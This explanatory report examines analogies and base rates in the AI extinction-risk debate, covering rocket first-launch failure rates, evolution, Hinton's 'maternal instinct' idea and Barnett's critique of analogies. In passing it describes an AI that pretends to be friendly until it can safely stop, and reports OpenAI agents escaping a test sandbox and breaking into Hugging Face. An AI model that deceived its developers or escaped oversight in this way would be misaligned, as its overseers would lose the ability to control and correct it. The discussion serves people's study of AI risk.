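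LeCun has kept to his view that large language models will not lead to human-level AI, but he does acknowledge risks. He told The Hub in 2023 that current language models were "intrinsically unsafe", and that if scaling them up did produce human-level intelligence, the result would be unsafe too. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, about a 2024 podcast, therefore goes too far in describing him as the only one of the three "godfathers of AI" who doesn't acknowledge the risks of advanced AI. If he is wrong about where language models lead, his own argument is a reason for alarm. His confidence rests on a different design replacing them, which he expected by mid-2028. In September 2026 he still didn't regard them as a viable path to human-level intelligence, according to the French publication Alliancy.

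The Hugging Face break-in has since tested two claims the motion's opponents made in 2023. LeCun expected developers to keep early systems in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could switch them off, but OpenAI's agents got out of theirs during a test. Mitchell told The Hub that AI systems had no agency, and that a well-known story about GPT-4 hiring a human worker left out how much a person had guided it. No person guided the agents to Hugging Face. People still dispute whether that counts as agency in Mitchell's sense, and neither the escape nor the break-in makes extinction much more probable by itself.

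Tegmark has moved from the general claim that AI poses an existential threat to a specific policy, a ban on superintelligence. His organisation, the Future of Life Institute, released a Statement on Superintelligence, and he debated the ban with the policy analyst Dean Ball. Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* includes a segment on the question "What's Your P(Doom)?", meaning the probability of an AI catastrophe. The Toronto debaters could argue their motion without giving such a number.

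In March 2026, people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answered the same survey before and after it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that afterwards, the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70% chance that "unimpeded" AI development would result in extinction or severe disempowerment. They had chosen to attend a discussion of the book, so the figure shows little about the wider public. But the word "unimpeded" removed the ambiguity that had divided LeCun and Bengio over whether to count the danger before or after people try to prevent it.

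## When the sides swap roles

LeCun, an optimist, used orangutans as a possibility proof. In FRI's 2023 project, the worried group offered a base rate, arguing that more intelligent species had "often" wiped out less intelligent ones. Under the role hypothesis, pessimists would offer the possibility proofs and optimists the base rates.

Either side can have a good reason to swap roles. One counterexample can disprove "always" as well as "never", so an optimist who hears that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can look for a single reassuring precedent. A pessimist who has already persuaded people that catastrophe is possible needs base rates to persuade them that it is likely.

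### Dogs, bees and corporations

Dogs are the most familiar reassuring case. People kept and bred the wolves that got on with them, and the descendants of those wolves seek out human company. This shows that selecting for good behaviour can instil a friendly motive. But the breeders were much cleverer than the wolves, could kill any animal that bit them, and had thousands of years. Unlike a wolf, an AI that is smarter than its developers might work out what they want and pretend to be friendly until it is safe to stop.

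Other reassuring comparisons put people in the animals' place. Humans protect honeybees because bees pollinate crops, and a house cat is safer and better fed than a wild one, so a more capable species sometimes looks after a less capable one. But humans also keep billions of chickens in cages and sheds, and they could lose interest in bees if machines pollinated crops more cheaply. Even comfortable captivity might count as an existential catastrophe, since Bostrom's definition includes the permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

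Corporations and states come closer to the example optimists need, because people can jointly restrain them even though they are far more capable than any one person. No individual could design and build an airliner alone, and no citizen could defeat a government's army. Yet courts fine corporations and sometimes break them up, and many governments leave office when they lose an election.

Corporations and states can be restrained partly because they consist of people. Someone has to carry out every order, and that person can refuse, leak the plan or testify later. An AI that needed no staff would lack this weakness. Much of the restraint also comes from other organisations of similar strength, so the analogy suits a world with many rival AIs better than a world with one. Restraint sometimes fails, as it did with the East India Company, and an optimist who calls control the normal outcome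 has to count such failures.

### "The only model we have"

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He wants companies to give AI systems "maternal instincts", and he expects that most of these systems would choose to keep them because they wouldn't want people to die.

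The example does show that a large gap in intelligence needn't stop the weaker party from getting its way. But natural selection, not the baby, produced the mother's instinct, by favouring mothers whose children survived, and AI companies would have to find another way to produce it. The baby's control is also narrow, since it can get itself fed at night but doesn't decide where the family lives. Hinton's comparison is therefore better evidence that people could be well looked after than that they could stay in charge. His word "most" is also a problem, because a single powerful AI that dropped the instinct could be dangerous unless the others restrained it.

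Taken literally, "the only model" implies that in every other case the more intelligent party controls the less intelligent one. That is an alarming base rate, and Hinton uses it to introduce a reassuring possibility proof. (A cat that gets its owner out of bed to serve breakfast might be a second exception.)

Hinton isn't an optimist either. Rogelberg reports that Hinton puts the chance of AI displacing and wiping out humans at 10% to 20%. He has also compared AI to a "cute tiger cub", saying you should worry unless you can be very sure it won't want to kill you when it grows up. The cub analogy puts the burden of proof on people who think AI is safe, and the baby analogy shows that they might be able to meet it.

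Hinton repeated the idea on Canadian radio in February 2026. A columnist on the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie objected that the metaphor "smuggles in a whole cargo of assumptions", including that care is feminine. The columnist granted that Hinton was probably using the only model he could think of, but a listener who accepts the model may also accept its assumptions.

### Evolution scored as a success

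Pessimists cite human evolution as a case of training that failed to instil its goal. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell, who writes on LessWrong, treats the same case as a great success. He argues that natural selection should be judged by how many copies of the relevant genes exist, not by whether people consciously try to spread them. He writes that if a typical great ape species scores 1 on this measure, humans score more than 10,000. In the disaster that pessimists predict, a system with the wrong goals would drive its maker's score to zero, whereas evolution's score rose enormously even though humans invented condoms.

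This refutes the claim that a mismatch between what a process selects for and what its product wants must end in total failure. Cannell also makes an argument about frequency. If intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, he would expect to find ruins left by extinct species of clever dinosaurs or elephants. He grants that nobody would be here to notice if our own lineage had failed, but points out that we could have found the remains of others.

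A simpler explanation for the missing ruins is that no other species on Earth ever built cities. If so, the sample is a single lineage, ours, and we could not have observed its failure. Laplace's rule gives a two-thirds chance that the next such process fails if human evolution counts as a failure, and a one-third chance if it counts as a success.

Commenters disputed the score itself. One argued that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total, and gave an example with two genes:

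- Carriers of gene A have slightly more offspring than other members of the species, but every copy of A slightly lowers everyone's offspring.
- Carriers of gene B have slightly fewer offspring, but every copy of B slightly raises everyone's.

Gene A spreads through the whole species and gene B disappears, even if this drives the species extinct. A large population therefore isn't what selection was "aiming" at, and people who could have more children but choose not to are failing by the relevant measure. Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and whole species, and that humans aren't a failure by any reasonable measure. Another commenter proposed total body mass as the measure, by which only cattle do better than humans, and only because people breed them for food.

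Cannell is right that the outcome so far isn't zero, and he fairly objects that it would be circular to cite our predicted extinction by AI as proof that evolution failed. But people who worry about AI want more than a score above zero. Cattle score very well by Cannell's measure, and few people would consider it a success for humanity to end up in their position.

### First attempts

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to the record of engineering. They restate Yudkowsky's earlier point that nobody can safely test methods on an AI strong enough to kill its makers, so the methods have to work "on the first try" (quoted in Steven Adler's review of the book). They support this with the histories of space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where skilled people often got something badly wrong in conditions they couldn't fully reproduce beforehand.

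Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, cites the Mars Polar Lander, which apparently crashed because its engineers had only approximated Mars in testing. He adds that a space agency can at least pay for another attempt. The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* called the book's five pages on reactors and Chernobyl "particularly misplaced" and wanted more of the growing evidence from AI systems themselves.

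These histories include only failures, so they don't give a failure rate. The Chernobyl reactor had been running for more than two years when it exploded in 1986, so it wasn't a first attempt. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942, worked as they had calculated. The failure rate is even harder to estimate in computer security, because a program that nobody has broken into may be secure or may just not have attracted a good enough attacker.

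Rocketry does have a usable count. In 2006, after SpaceX's first Falcon 1 fell into the Pacific, the online magazine The Space Review tallied the first orbital launch attempt of every rocket family to correct the popular belief that most new rockets fail on their first flight. It found 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) reported that brand-new rockets had failed on half their first flights since 1990, but on only three in ten since 2000. For comparison, Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* counted eight failures among all 259 orbital launch attempts of 2024.

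| Launches counted | Source | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt of each rocket family, to 2006 | The Space Review | 48 | 21 | 44% |
| First flights of brand-new rockets, 2000 to 2013 | Seradata | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| All orbital attempts in 2024 | Slingshot Aerospace | 259 | 8 | 3% |

A first launch is about fourteen times as likely to fail as a typical launch in 2024, so the pessimists' choice of reference class matters a great deal. First launches are the right class if controlling superintelligence will be a first attempt. But if each new model is only a little more capable than the last, a developer's record across many models might be the better comparison.

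Rocket engineers also argue about the reference class. Another article in The Space Review called it unreasonable to judge modern rockets by the earliest launches, when essentially nobody knew how to build one. But the later figures don't prove that first flights have become safer, because if the failure rate were still 50%, ten flights would have three or fewer failures about 17% of the time.

The gap between predicted and actual failures may be more instructive than the failure rate itself. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely, who both worked at NASA, report that new rockets have failed far more often in early flights than formal risk assessments predicted. The assessments usually model a mature rocket, whose early faults have already been found through testing and flight. Anyone who estimates the safety of a new AI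 system from the behaviour of well-tested older ones risks the same mistake.

Even so, 44% is well below the near-certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They could treat this figure as a minimum, since rocket engineers have a precise theory of what they are building and AI companies, in Adler's paraphrase, are still practising alchemy. But rockets also fail for reasons specific to rockets, such as having to carry huge amounts of explosive fuel with very little spare weight for safety margins. The 25 rockets that reached orbit on the first try, more than half of the total, are also possibility proofs for the optimist.

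The rocketry analogy can't support the claim that the first failure with AI would leave no chance to try again. SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets and reached orbit with the fourth, in 2008.

### Abrupt jumps

The first try would be more dangerous if AI went from manageable to overwhelming in one leap, leaving little time to practise. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, debated at length whether such leaps are common. Yudkowsky thinks progress could be abrupt, and compares AI to a nuclear pile, where a small change can turn a fading reaction into a runaway one. He also points to start-ups that succeeded where large companies had failed.

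Christiano argued from a base rate. He said that when something is obviously valuable, many people work on it, and that most progress is gradual in fields with a lot of spending. In his view, Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a leap in AI would apply just as well to solar panels, semiconductors or better fusion reactors, so if the reasons were good, the record should contain many leaps. He thought nuclear weapons were an exception, but a strong physical argument supported that leap, and he didn't find the parallel argument for AI convincing.

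He said he was predicting that performance would grow fairly continuously, "not that AI isn't risky". Both men are worried about AI, so this is a dispute over base rates between pessimists.

One objection to Christiano's approach was that if a small group built a transformative AI with some new technique, a defender of gradual progress could exclude the case afterwards by saying that the technique's field had never been crowded. Christiano replied that an uncrowded technology does sometimes overtake the leading one, but that this accounts for a minority of progress. He added that in big fields people usually notice a promising new technology, and invest heavily in it, well before it takes the lead.

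AI Impacts measured sudden jumps in progress by how many years the previous trend would have taken to produce the same gain. If a machine's speed had been rising by 1 mph a year and then rose by 100 mph at once, the jump would be worth about a century. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined 38 trends and found that 20 contained at least one jump worth ten years or more, and 15 contained one worth a century or more. It counted 88 jumps of at least ten years, which came from 63 separate events. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) gives a stricter count of only the clear breaks from the earlier trend. It lists ten events worth more than a century of progress and five worth between ten and a hundred years, leaving 48 less certain ones.

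Twenty of the 38 trends jumped, but that 53% overstates the chance that a given technology will jump. The trends came from 21 case studies that AI Impacts had collected because they looked potentially discontinuous, so the share among all technologies must be lower by an unknown amount. The totals also don't separate heavily funded fields from neglected ones, and Christiano's argument depends on that distinction. The ten clear cases are still possibility proofs that rule out the view that technology never jumps.

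According to AI Impacts' collection of historic trends, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, increased the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. The figure is so large because the speed of ships had been improving very slowly. The cable failed within weeks, and it took until 1866 to lay one that lasted, which AI Impacts counts as a further jump of 1,335 years. The 1858 cable was thus both an abrupt advance and a failed first attempt, and its backers could try again.

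Neither of these base rates is a probability of catastrophe, but a pessimist can use them as steps towards one. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI leaps past the point where people could stop it, and that the first attempt to control it then fails as often as a first rocket launch. The chance of losing control that way is

0.25 × 0.44 = 11%

before allowing for failures that people would survive. The 25% is a guess, and the 44% may not carry over to AI. An estimate built this way can still be alarming without being anywhere near certain.

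### Eleven analogies from one post

The cases so far were fairly easy to sort by role. Most analogies in the debate aren't, as a list in Matthew Barnett's 2024 post *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* shows. He wrote the post before co-writing the Mechanize essay on the evolution argument. It quotes ten comparisons by different people and discusses an eleventh at length. Barnett doesn't sort them by role, so the classification in the last column of the table is this report's, based on the quotations in his post.

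| Speaker | AI, or the problem of AI, is like | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves | Illustration |
| Rob Wiblin, podcast host | Predicting octopuses when only their sea-snail ancestors exist | Illustration |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | An unseen actress playing a character | Illustration |
| Nate Soares | Apes that evolution selected for genetic fitness | Possibility proof, used for a forecast |
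| Norbert Wiener, mathematician | The sorcerer's apprentice | Illustration |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Nuclear war, in which everyone loses | Illustration |
| Joe Carlsmith | An engineered virus that gets out | Illustration |
| Ajeya Cotra, AI risk researcher | Corporations, whose aims differ from those of their members | Possibility proof, with a hint of frequency |
| Ezra Klein, journalist | Summoning something through a portal | Illustration |
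| SKLUUG, a blogger | *Terminator* | Illustration |
| Ajeya Cotra, citing an art podcast | Raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee | Possibility proof |

Eight of the eleven analogies on Barnett's list are illustrations, and none is a base rate. Most can't be possibility proofs because the thing described never happened. No aliens have visited, and the sorcerer's apprentice is a fable. Carlsmith's virus analogy would become a possibility proof if he named a real escape, such as the smallpox that apparently got out of a Birmingham laboratory in 1978 and killed a photographer. Cotra says that corporations "pretty often" pursue aims that no simple average of their members would explain. This is a claim about frequency, but she gives no count. Barnett collected the examples to criticise them, so his list may not be typical, but it suggests that many analogies are neither possibility proofs nor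 base rates.

Barnett complains that people mistake such pictures for arguments, and that speakers often intend this. A picture gives the impression of a specific, credible model of AI when no such model exists. He accepts that the chimpanzee analogy shows misalignment is logically possible, but asks why Cotra would choose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever if she wanted to show what AI will probably be like. He says speakers pick the animal that evokes the image they want. He makes the same point about the analogy to human evolution, where the obvious alternative is learning within a lifetime.

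He also thinks the criticism is selective. He recalls getting much more pushback for comparing AI to domesticated animals on forums like LessWrong than he would expect for comparing it to aliens, though he admits his memory may be unreliable. He finds this irrational, since people have never met an alien but have long experience of dogs. He advises relying much less on analogies and arguing from detailed models and evidence.

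Barnett then offered his own picture, in which AIs will be "born directly into our society" and shaped to fill human roles, working with people and befriending them. Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong commenter, replied that this was an analogy too. He argued that it evokes human children, and that the idea of AIs being everywhere and talking to us constantly is reassuring only because of that association. The same words would be frightening if they described an inscrutable alien mind. Ruthenis thought a hidden analogy was worse than an open one, because readers can see what an open one assumes and challenge it. Barnett answered that he had deliberately labelled the passage as a picture, and he edited the post to make this clearer. The label didn't remove the problem he was describing, since a reader can remember the image and forget the label.

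Ruthenis also asked for an argument about AI risk without analogies that was still short and vivid enough for the public. Barnett said he didn't need to supply one to make a narrow point about analogies. That is fair, but it leaves open whether his advice would work outside technical discussions.

Other commenters defended analogies by claiming less for them. One proposed that if two things are alike in some ways, they may, rather than must, be alike in others, and the next step is to check. This is Bartha's modal reading of analogy. Another said that critics should judge an analogy by the point it is meant to support, not by the thing it mentions. Physicists compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and nobody objects that strings are made of matter. By this standard, the chimpanzee and golden retriever analogies are both acceptable, as long as each speaker claims only that AI could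 turn out that way.

One commenter defended the unequal pushback. They thought the alien comparison misleads less because it makes our ignorance explicit, whereas a familiar comparison makes people overconfident. Barnett disagreed, since "alien" makes him think of a Hollywood creature bent on extermination. The commenter also suggested that people with limited time mostly criticise bad arguments for conclusions they reject. If so, the pushback Barnett noticed on LessWrong, where many readers fear AI, would run the other way in places where most readers don't.

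A further reply ranked analogies as weak evidence, below models and reference classes, and proposed a test for telling an analogy from a reference class. If each side can easily answer with a rival class, they are trading analogies, and the less people dispute a reference class, the better it is. First launches pass this test fairly well when used to forecast how the next new rocket will do, although engineers disagree about which decades to include. When applied to superintelligence, the same 48 launches are an analogy, and an optimist can answer with the 259 launches of 2024.
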